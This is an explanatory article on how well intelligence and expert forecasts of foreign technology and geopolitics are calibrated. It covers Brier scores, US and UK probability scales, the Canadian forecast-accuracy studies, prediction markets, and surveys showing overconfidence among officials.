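# Calibration and overconfidence in intelligence and expert forecasts of foreign technology

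## What a calibrated forecast is and how intelligence estimates express doubt

Governments often have to decide what to build, buy or forbid before they know what technology a rival will have, so they turn to forecasts by intelligence agencies and outside experts. These forecasters usually indicate how sure they are. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. Mandel and Barnes (2014) note in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that meteorologists and bridge players are very well calibrated, while physicians may not be. Intelligence organisations seldom measure their calibration. Their analysts rarely give numerical probabilities, nobody routinely records what happened afterwards, and Mandel and Barnes suspect some apprehension about what the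 results would reveal.

A December 1957 estimate (CIA, 1957) shows the difficulty. It forecast that the Soviet Union "will probably have a first operational capability with up to 10 prototype" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (CIA, 1957), a briefing from the same month, reports that the agencies had previously expected this in 1960 or 1961.

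A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%, so the outcome could not show whether "probably" was the right word here. If ten missiles were ready in March 1959, the word would look well chosen, but an agency that had written "almost certainly" or "there is an even chance" could claim the same success. If no missile was ready until 1961, the drafters could reply that "probably" always left room for failure. On the scale that US analysts use today, they would have a point: the word now means 55–80%, so such forecasts should fail between 20% and 45% of the time. Even the event was hard to pin down. After the window had closed, the agencies admitted in a further *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department has published, that they could not "state with certainty" when the missile had become operational.

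If analysts write "probably" a hundred times and only 40 of the events happen, they have been overconfident, which means they stated probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, or ranges narrower, than their record justifies. If 95 happen, they have been underconfident, with probabilities closer to 50%, or ranges wider, than their record justifies. Both optimistic and alarming forecasts can be overconfident. So can forecasts that sound cautious, as when an analyst keeps giving a 5% chance to events that happen 20% of the time.

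Calibration alone is a low bar. Imagine a hundred suspected weapons programmes, of which 20 produce a weapon within ten years. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen before anyone considers the particulars of the case, is 20%. An analyst who says 20% for every programme has perfect calibration and is no help at all in telling the dangerous programmes from the idle ones. What that analyst lacks is discrimination, the skill of giving higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. A colleague who says 60% for the 20 programmes that succeed and 40% for the 80 that fail has perfect discrimination and is badly underconfident. (Base rates also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes them. Countries with a research reactor and countries with an enrichment plant would give very different answers.)

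### The Brier score

The usual way to put a number on all this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Mandel and Barnes write it as

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, since the gap is always a half.

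A forecaster who says 90% ten times and is right seven times adds 0.1² = 0.01 for each hit and 0.9² = 0.81 for each miss. The total is 2.50 and the average is 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%. If the same forecaster had said 70% each time, each hit would have added 0.09 and each miss 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The forecaster has the same knowledge in both cases, but exaggerating its certainty removes the whole advantage over always saying 50%.

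The arithmetic generalises. If events of some kind happen with frequency p and the forecaster always says f, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term by picking a different f, and the second is smallest when f equals p, so the best policy is to state the probability one really believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. (They can also split the score into parts for calibration and discrimination, which helps with a large body of real forecasts.)

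A low Brier score may reflect easy questions. If events happen one time in 20, a forecaster who knows only that base rate and always says 5% scores under 0.05. Ten forecasts are also too few to judge by, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% each time will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the chance of getting 70 or fewer right is below one in a million, provided that the forecasts are independent. Forecasts of foreign technology often are not independent, and a hundred judgments about one missile programme that all rest on the same misread radar data may be closer to one forecast than to a hundred.

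### Whether, when and how much

The 1957 sentence combines three kinds of forecast: whether the Soviet Union will have the missile by a certain date, when it will get it, and how many it will have. Each kind needs a different test, and overconfidence looks different in each.

A forecast of whether a technology will exist by a given date needs one probability and a yes-or-no outcome. Forecasters are overconfident if the events they give a 95% probability happen only four times in five, or if those they give "almost no chance" happen one time in six. The outcome also needs a definition, and *The Soviet ICBM Program*, the CIA's text of the 1957 estimate, provides careful ones in a footnote. It defines a first operational capability as a total of 10 prototypes in the hands of trained units at completed launching sites, and a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles. (Later estimates call the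 date at which the first unit of a weapon system is ready for use its initial operational capability, or IOC.) The footnote calls both figures arbitrary, which they are, but unlike a vague definition, they can be checked. However, the forecast has "up to 10" where the footnote has "a total of 10", so four missiles on their pads in June 1959 would have met the forecast's wording but not the footnote's.

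A forecast of when a technology will arrive can be a single date or, better, a range of dates with a probability attached. Overconfidence here means ranges that are too narrow, as when only four in ten of a long series of 80% ranges contain the true date, instead of about eight in ten. A forecaster whose dates are always two years too early has a different fault, a bias in one direction, though a wide enough range would still include the true date. Dates with probabilities also forecast whether the technology will arrive by a given time. Someone who puts 10% on arrival before 2030 and 90% on arrival before 2036 has made two forecasts that anyone can score, and has left 10% for later or never.

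The 1957 window was twelve months wide, which looks narrow for a date that the same agencies had just brought forward by about two years. Eleven months later a review group, in a paper from the files of the CIA (1958), expected a limited capability probably during 1959 and more likely in the second half, mostly outside the earlier window. The group's CIA member disagreed, and thought that an emergency capability with unproven missiles could come before the end of 1958 if it did not exist already. Anyone who scores these forecasts has to decide which estimate to count. The last one before the event will nearly always look best, but the people planning missile defences and bomber bases needed the earlier ones.

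Forecasts of quantity are usually ranges as well. In September 1961 the agencies estimated, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, also from the State Department, that the Soviet Union would have about 75–125 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1963. They gave no probability for the range, so if the true number had been 140, a reader could not have told whether the drafters had been overconfident or whether this was one of the misses they allowed for. Quantities depend on both what the other government chooses and what its engineers can do, so an analyst can be right that a rival is able to build a weapon but far off on how many it will build. The same drafters thought that the Soviet force was still small chiefly because Moscow had decided to deploy few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

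### How an estimate is written

In the United States, the formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question. Iran Watch (2007) describes NIEs as the agencies' most authoritative judgments on national security, mainly concerned with the likely course of future events. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the CIA office that wrote them from 1952 to 1967. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career, calls that office's predictive record "decidedly mixed". An NIE opens with a page or two of conclusions, called key judgments, and many readers will read only these.

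The November 2007 NIE on Iran judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. The CIA quotes this first key judgment at the head of a later study, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. A footnote, in the text that the Acronym Institute reproduces, limits "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design, weaponization and covert uranium work. Iran's declared enrichment was outside this definition, so it could continue without making the judgment wrong. Two years earlier, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out, the agencies had judged, also with "high confidence", that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The two judgments are in tension but do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can suspend a programme and remain determined to have the bomb one day.

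Both documents attach "high confidence" to a judgment where a reader might look for a probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, announced in its official release of the 2007 key judgments that all NIEs would include a text box explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence (ODNI 2007). Stricter rules followed in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms, each term with its own percentage range. The directive has had technical amendments, but a July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA)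 sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
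| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Unlike the American scale, the British scale has gaps between its probability bands, so an exact 50% has no British term. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Neither scale has a term for 0% or 100%.

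PHIA prefers words because numbers would make judgments look overly precise when most of them do not rest on quantitative data. But words make the test of calibration coarser. An agency whose "likely" events happen 56% of the time fits the American scale as well as one whose "likely" events happen 79% of the time. Computing a Brier score also requires someone to turn the word into a number. An event that happens after an analyst called it "likely" adds about 0.20 if the scorer reads the word as 55%, and 0.04 if the scorer reads it as 80%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) counts how many parts each style of expression divides the probability scale into. Whole percentages give 101 and the official terms give seven. Older phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess" give only two, because they convey little more than that the writer thinks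 the statement is probably true.

Analysts may rarely use the official seven-term scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited applied it, and that colleagues mostly used "likely" and "unlikely". This is one person's memory, but if it is typical, the scale analysts use in practice is closer to two terms than seven.

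On paper, the US and UK governments now ask for forecasts that can be scored. ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can later assess the forecast's accuracy. *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) calls for falsifiable judgments with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The 1957 missile forecast, made half a century before either rule existed, comes close to meeting both.

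### Confidence levels

A confidence level is a rating of low, moderate or high for the basis of a judgment in an intelligence estimate. It is separate from the judgment's probability. ODNI bases the rating on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. British analysts rate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. Even a high-confidence judgment "is not a fact or a certainty", according to the 2007 text box, which the blog Never Yet Melted (2007) copied at the time.

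Friedman and colleagues use a coin toss to distinguish probability from confidence. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and be highly confident in that estimate, because they know all there is to know about the toss. In a weapons forecast, an analyst who calls a rival's missile test this year "likely, with low confidence" thinks a test is probable but has so little evidence that one new photograph could reverse that view. An analyst who gives it "an even chance, with high confidence" knows the programme well and has good reason to think a test is as likely as not.

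The agencies were slow to make this distinction, and it is still not firm. In a paper with research up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University traces confidence levels to the 1950s, when analysts used them much like margins of error on numerical estimates, such as those of Soviet production. In 1976, as part of an experiment later described in a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the scheme. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state confidence but didn't define it. Senior readers complained, and since 2015 the directive has forbidden analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

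That rule stops analysts from mixing the two scales but still lets them leave one out. In the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Friedman and colleagues found none of the official probability terms in the key judgments, although the report printed the whole scale. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin meant to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader would naturally conclude that the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable, which may or may not have been the case.

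The value of the second scale, for confidence, is also disputed. The National Intelligence University paper points out that the same factors drive both ratings and that some pairs make no sense. An analyst cannot have low confidence that an invasion is almost certain, because evidence that weak could not support near-certainty. On this view, a careful analyst with poor sources has already moved the probability towards the base rate, and a "low confidence" label encourages the reader to discount it a second time. The best reply is in the British guidance, where PHIA says that confidence can also explain how susceptible a judgment is to change. A minister who hears "likely, with low confidence" then knows that it may be worth waiting for better information. Confidence in that sense can be checked separately, since low-confidence judgments should shift more from one edition of an estimate to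 the next. Events that analysts call "likely" should still happen 55–80% of the time, whatever the stated confidence.

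## Real intelligence forecasts scored against events

Abbot Smith, for many years Sherman Kent's deputy in the CIA office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates, tried to check old estimates by marking each judgment right or wrong and working out the share that were right, but he gave up. In a classified 1969 article, *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he explained why he could not give his audiences the "batting average" they kept asking for.

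The agencies had produced between 1,200 and 1,500 NIEs since 1950, and Smith guessed that these contained at least 25,000 judgments. Most were background remarks in subordinate clauses that nobody had disputed at the time. Even if 95% of them proved right, he thought, that would be about as meaningful as a major-league team's average against amateurs. Scoring only the important judgments would help, but people disagree about which ones are important, and a dull clause can matter a lot. Smith imagined an analyst in 1958 writing that "no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". Hardly anyone would have questioned the statement then, but in hindsight it would have been among the worst errors.

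Many judgments could not be checked against an outcome. Some concerned how another country would respond to an action the United States never took, and others concerned things that stayed hidden, such as whether a foreign leader had been in trouble. An estimate could also change its own outcome. If analysts warned that something would probably happen and the US government then prevented it, the lack of an event is poor evidence against the warning.

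Vague wording also made estimates hard to score. The September 1962 estimate on Cuba never stated that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles there, but Smith admitted that it gave readers that impression. He also asked how to score a "probably", which he took to mean 60 or 65%, when the event did not happen. Scoring many forecasts together solves that problem, and a random sample of a few hundred judgments would be enough if there are too many to score. His points about easy questions and vague wording are harder to answer, and they come up again in every later study.

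Between 1955 and 1962 the agencies wrote almost 150 "validity studies", each comparing an estimate with later events. Most found the main conclusions valid, but the studies gave no percentages and seem to have had no common rule for what counted as valid. In the 1970s, evaluators kept a running score of political estimates for one year, but half of the events never resolved.

*Assessing estimative accuracy* describes the more common practice, in which evaluators grade how analysts reached their judgments and hold inquests after notorious failures. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) say that many intelligence officers prefer this approach, but object that experts who review their own work this way often draw the wrong lessons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that a review led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy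 director of central intelligence, found US intelligence right about three times in four overall. Without the probabilities attached to the judgments, that figure can't show whether the agencies were calibrated. Being right three times in four would fit judgments marked "likely" but would show serious overconfidence in judgments marked "almost certain".

### The Canadian forecasts

The first large study with probabilities was possible because of preparation by Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The secretariat writes for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. In the magazine Policy Options, David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, recalls that Barnes had given his analysts a fixed set of probability words, each with a number. "Very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain"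 meant 90%. The numbers stayed in the internal versions of the reports, and clients saw only the words. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met Mandel.

Mandel and Barnes collected all 3,881 judgments from the division's reports between March 2005 and December 2011. About a quarter explained events rather than forecasting them, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Excluding both groups left 2,315 forecasts, of which 1,943 had numerical probabilities. The others used words like "could" and "might", which the division thought too vague to translate into numbers. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

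Two experts from outside the division then judged whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged. The experts could give a clear answer for 1,562 of the numbered forecasts. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 of these, which either came from teams or lacked some of the data, and analysed the remaining 1,514. These came from 15 analysts, but managers and colleagues had reviewed them, so the scores reflect the organisation's work as much as the individuals'. Barnes was measuring his own division, which is not ideal, but he did not code the outcomes.

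The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

B = VI − DI + CI

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The parts come from sorting the forecasts by stated probability. The division's scale had nine points, from 0 to 100%. Let N be the number of forecasts, Nₖ the number at point k, fₖ the probability at that point, ōₖ the share of events at that point that happened, and ō the share of all the events that happened. Then

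VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

VI, the variance, depends only on the events. It is the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate as every forecast. A value of 0.240 means that about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, so the base rate alone was little help in predicting them.

DI measures discrimination, and it is large when events that analysts called likely happened far more often than average and events they called unlikely happened far less often. DI cannot exceed the variance, and here it reached 76% of that maximum. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock reached about 20%. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones.

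CI, the calibration term, is the only one that increases when stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies. With perfect calibration it would be zero. Here it was 0.016, the square root of which is about 0.127, so a typical stated probability was about 13 percentage points away from the observed frequency.

Most of that gap was underconfidence. On average, the probabilities were about eight percentage points too close to 50%. The median shortfall was 10.6 points on questions that experts had rated harder and 4.4 on easier ones. It was also larger on questions that mattered more to policy. People in experiments usually show the reverse pattern, with the most overconfidence on the hardest questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts became more careful as the stakes rose because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers. Surveys of officials tend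 to find overconfidence, perhaps because respondents answer alone and without being held accountable. Despite their caution, the analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60%, the range that commits a forecaster least.

Smith's problem with vague wording affected about 20% of the numbered forecasts, for which the coders could not say clearly whether the event had happened. If these forecasts were in fact wrong, leaving them out would make the analysts look more accurate than they were. Mandel and Barnes therefore put them back, counting an outcome as 0.25 if the evidence leaned against the event, 0.75 if it leaned in favour and 0.5 if nobody could tell. The Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead put back the forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. On the harsher assumption that the analysts did no better on the ambiguous cases than someone who always says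 50%, the overall score would be about 0.11, which is still good.

### Correcting the underconfidence

A forecaster who is underconfident in a steady way is easy to correct, at least on paper. Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities by a rule derived from the forecaster's past record. Mandel and Barnes used

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the original probability, t the adjusted one and a a number that sets the strength of the correction. The formula raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is greater than 1, every probability moves away from 50%. They tried values from 1 to 3 and found the best calibration at a = 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11, so the new odds are 11 to 1, or 92%. In the same way 60% becomes 71%, 90% becomes 99% and 25% becomes 8%.

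This correction reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to the nearest point on the division's own scale, reduced it to 4.6 points. The overall Brier score would improve only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and therefore does not change discrimination.

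Mandel and Barnes fitted the exponent to the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new forecasts. The simpler version turns every 90% forecast into 100%. That may improve the average, but it would make an agency claim certainty, for which the US and British scales have no term. Readers who have learned that a source is underconfident may already adjust for it, and they would overcorrect if its forecasts had been adjusted before they saw them.

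Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the Canadian formula without first studying their own record. This warning matters a lot for foreign technology. If analysts give new weapons a 75% chance of arriving by a stated date and only half of the weapons do, the expected Brier score is 0.31. The formula would change 75% to 92% and raise the score to about 0.42, which is worse.

### Whether the questions were easy

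In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the study, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers (2014) accepted the results but doubted that they showed unusual skill. They pointed out that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. Tetlock's experts, who had done much worse, had forecast anonymously and often five years or more ahead. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts gave the right answer with near certainty. The experts who rated some questions as "harder" already knew the outcomes, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what those questions were being compared with.

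Some of the score may come from a sound but unremarkable expectation that most things will stay as they are. With a base rate between 40 and 60%, nobody could have scored well by predicting that none of the events would happen. But Mandel and Barnes counted negative statements as events too, so that base rate does not show that about half the situations changed. For example, one forecast gave a 90% chance that distrust would prevent two parties from forming a stronger alliance, and it counted as a success if they went on as before.

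Mandel and Barnes (2017) addressed the objection with more data in a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They examined 3,622 forecasts, translated the wording of 2,013 into numbers, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. They then looked for signs that easy questions had produced the result. If reports contained a mass of trivial forecasts, as Smith feared, the key judgments at the front should have scored worse than the rest, but they scored just as well. Forecasts of 5% or less or 95% or more also discriminated less well than the others, when they should have discriminated best if analysts were reserving near certainty for easy questions.

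This is good evidence against Smith's version of the worry, in which padding inflates the average. It is weaker evidence against Tetlock and Mellers's version, because both tests compare the Canadian questions only with one another. If the whole set was easy, the forecasts could look equally good on every part of it. To find out whether it was easy, someone would have to ask other forecasters the same questions.

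The second study's scores also leave out the 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, that Mandel and Barnes could not translate into probabilities. When they assigned 50% to all of these, the analysts still did much better than various kinds of guesswork, but a minister who reads that something "could" happen has not really received a forecast. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian work and found the same accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. But they also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the probability words themselves. The scores above therefore measure the forecasts as the analysts meant them, and the forecasts as their clients understood them may have been less accurate.

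The main limit of these studies as evidence about forecasts of foreign technology is that the 1,514 forecasts cover Middle Eastern and African affairs, mostly within a year. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in discrimination or underconfidence between short forecasts and longer ones, but the longer ones looked only six months to about a year ahead. Weapons estimates often look several years ahead, at programmes that the other government is hiding, and the outcome may stay secret long after the forecast date. An analyst of missile guidance may have had only two or three chances in a career to learn from mistakes, far fewer than an analyst who is well calibrated on whether a government will fall within months. Scored estimates of nuclear programmes are closer to weapons forecasting.

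### Scoring forecasts that have no numbers

Most published estimates have no underlying numerical probabilities for a researcher to recover. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a way to score such estimates in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They extracted every unconditional forecast from a document, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Several readers then wrote down the probability that the text implied for each forecast, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people, who saw neither the document nor the probabilities, decided whether each event had happened.

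They tried this on 14 documents about Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were the declassified key judgments of NIEs on Iraq's stability and on global terrorism. The team could determine the outcomes of 187 of the documents' 237 forecasts. Readers generally agreed fairly well on what the forecasts meant. But when the Iraq estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, three readers took this to mean a 70%, 50% and 30% chance that Turkey would do so. The two people who checked the outcome then disagreed on whether Turkey had done so.

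Calibration was reasonable, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the inferred probability and the observed frequency. Forecasts at the top of the scale were somewhat overconfident, since only 41 of the 51 events with an inferred probability of about 90% happened. Lehner and colleagues estimate that errors in judging outcomes could account for part of that shortfall. Discrimination was poor, with an average inferred probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for those that did not. In the Iraq NIE the two averages were almost the same, at 62% and 58%, though they rest on only 26 events.

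Lehner and colleagues argue that the low discrimination comes from what authors choose to print. In a short document for senior officials, authors leave out the obvious, concentrate on difficult questions, and prefer to write about what they expect to happen. Most of the forecasts therefore fall between 50 and 90%, where even a perfectly calibrated author would show little discrimination. This selection makes the forecasters look worse than they are, the reverse of Smith's problem. The argument fairly excuses low average discrimination across many documents, but the officials who read the Iraq estimate still had little help in telling which of its forecasts to rely on.

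Readers scored most of the documents years later, so hindsight might have led them to give higher probabilities to events they knew had happened. But they scored three of the Stratfor documents at the start of the forecast period, before anyone could know the outcomes. Calibration was about the same for those three, so hindsight probably did not create the result.

### The agencies' internal prediction market

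The inferred-probability method also allowed a comparison missing from the Canadian studies, between different forecasters answering the same questions. US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where staff used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. The price of a share served as the market's probability for that event. Thousands had joined, and several hundred traded regularly.

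Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports were well respected, and each gave the consensus of expert analysts from several agencies. The researchers turned the forecasts into questions, 71 of them with precise conditions, and posted them on the prediction market. They also recruited five experienced analysts who had not written the reports. Two or three of these analysts assessed most questions, and no question was assessed by all five. Each analyst first gave their own probability for the event, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. They then gave a probability that also took account of recent news, and finally revised their own.

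The probabilities from the reports missed the outcome (1 or 0) by 0.416 on average, and the market's missed by 0.302. Traders had later news, because the questions appeared on the market 13 to 237 days after a report came out. But the market's lead was smaller for the questions with the longest delay, and when the readers could add recent news to the reports' forecasts, the average error fell only to 0.394. Better information therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

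Neither source was well calibrated. Stastny and Lehner grouped the forecasts into five bands:

| Middle of band | Reports: forecasts | Reports: share that happened | Market: forecasts | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Most of the events did not happen. The table implies a base rate of about 18%, and a forecaster who said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15 (lower is better). In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) later calculated scores of 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports. The comparison is rough because his averages give more weight to questions with more readers. On these questions, the reports did about as well as always saying 50%, which would score 0.25.

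Stastny and Lehner thought the questions unusually difficult. The way they drafted them may also have mattered. In their invented example, a report says a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence", while the market question asks whether clashes between two groups will kill at least 100 people within one week, including ten on each side, before a set date. That event is much narrower than the one in the report, so someone who answers the question based on the report's tone will give it too high a probability. The traders' and readers' own forecasts also predicted too many events, which suggests that the questions caused at least part of the error.

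Mandel's main objection is that the readers had just written down their own forecasts when the researchers asked them to set these aside and judge what the report implied. He doubts that anyone can do this. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports, and the readers who were most accurate in their own forecasts also inferred the most accurate ones. On his reading, Stastny and Lehner had compared the market with five analysts who did not trade on it. The forecasts those analysts made before reading the reports scored 0.194, almost the same as the market, and the ones they made afterward scored 0.150. Since five people working alone had done as well as the market, the study gave no reason to credit the market's success to the crowd.

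Some of these findings are less damaging than they sound. A report and a well-informed reader should agree to some extent even if the reader is unbiased, because both describe the same world. The match between the readers' two kinds of accuracy is based on only five people. But the reports were clearly hard to interpret, since the probabilities that readers inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. An average over two or three such readings may be a poor measure of what the writers believed. It is a better measure of what an official would have learned from the report, and by that standard a score of 0.252 is a serious criticism of how the agencies write, whatever their experts know.

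The reports were still of some use. In 37 cases, readers moved their own probability away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of these they became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner infer that the analysis in a report can be more useful than its predictions.

There is less evidence on how forecasters outside government compare. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a large forecasting tournament on world events, and a team led by Tetlock and Mellers won it. Tetlock and Mellers, who are not neutral because they led that team, say that their best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Tetlock and Mellers themselves warn against such comparisons. They also cite a 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, which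 said that methods from the tournament had reportedly produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence community's own. They give no figures for this and do not say whether the government forecasts came from the prediction market, written reports or something else.

Mandel proposes a cleaner trial, in which the agencies would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way. Some analysts would answer in the official probability words and others in numbers, so nobody would have to guess afterwards what a report had meant.

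## Surveys and experiments on officials' probability judgments

Researchers who score written reports often have to guess how sure the writers were. Surveys avoid this by asking officials for numerical probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) presents the largest published collection of these judgments. Friedman gathered them from 2015 to 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. The 1,894 participants came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Almost three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90% of the students took part, so the results do not just reflect people who enjoy such exercises.

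Each official gave the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments, 50,408 of them as percentages and the others in official probability words. (His subtotals add up to slightly more than 63,130, and he does not explain why.)

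Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but as their stated probability rose from 10% to 90%, the share of true statements rose by only 25 points. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The article's introduction has 58% instead of 57%, without explanation. Friedman's charts use smoothed curves, so one figure may come from the curve and the other from a direct count.

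The average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. About 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25, and 16% scored worse than they could have expected to by picking probabilities at random. The officials knew something about the subjects, but overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty in every answer.

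The officials' careers did not depend on their answers, and they put much less work into a survey than into a real decision. Friedman therefore treats the results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because people tend to stay close to their first guess and leaders often have little else to rely on. In his example, senior members of the George W. Bush administration did little systematic work on the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that US forces could stabilise the country.

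The number of judgments also overstates the amount of evidence, because they concern only a few hundred distinct questions and one misleading question could produce many errors. But all 19 classes were overconfident, and Friedman found similar results in almost any subset of the questions, so a few misleading questions are unlikely to explain the overconfidence.

### The lean towards yes

The officials made larger errors when they thought a statement was true. They were off by 33 percentage points on statements they gave a 90% chance of being true, and by 22 points on those they gave a 10% chance. This suggests a tendency towards false positives, or judging false statements to be true. However, the survey could also have produced this pattern by including too many plausible but false statements.

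Friedman tested this by writing 280 questions in two opposite versions. For example, some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less because a tie is possible. The totals averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions, so answers to each version were about five points too high on average. A bias of that size is enough to explain the difference between the 33-point and 22-point errors, but it leaves about 27 points of overconfidence in both directions.

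Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Either habit would affect an agency that asks its analysts whether a rival is building a certain weapon. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that the focus on a nuclear programme may have encouraged the mistake, and that analysts should divide their probability among all the possible uses. Asking half of the analysts the opposite question would also be an easy check.

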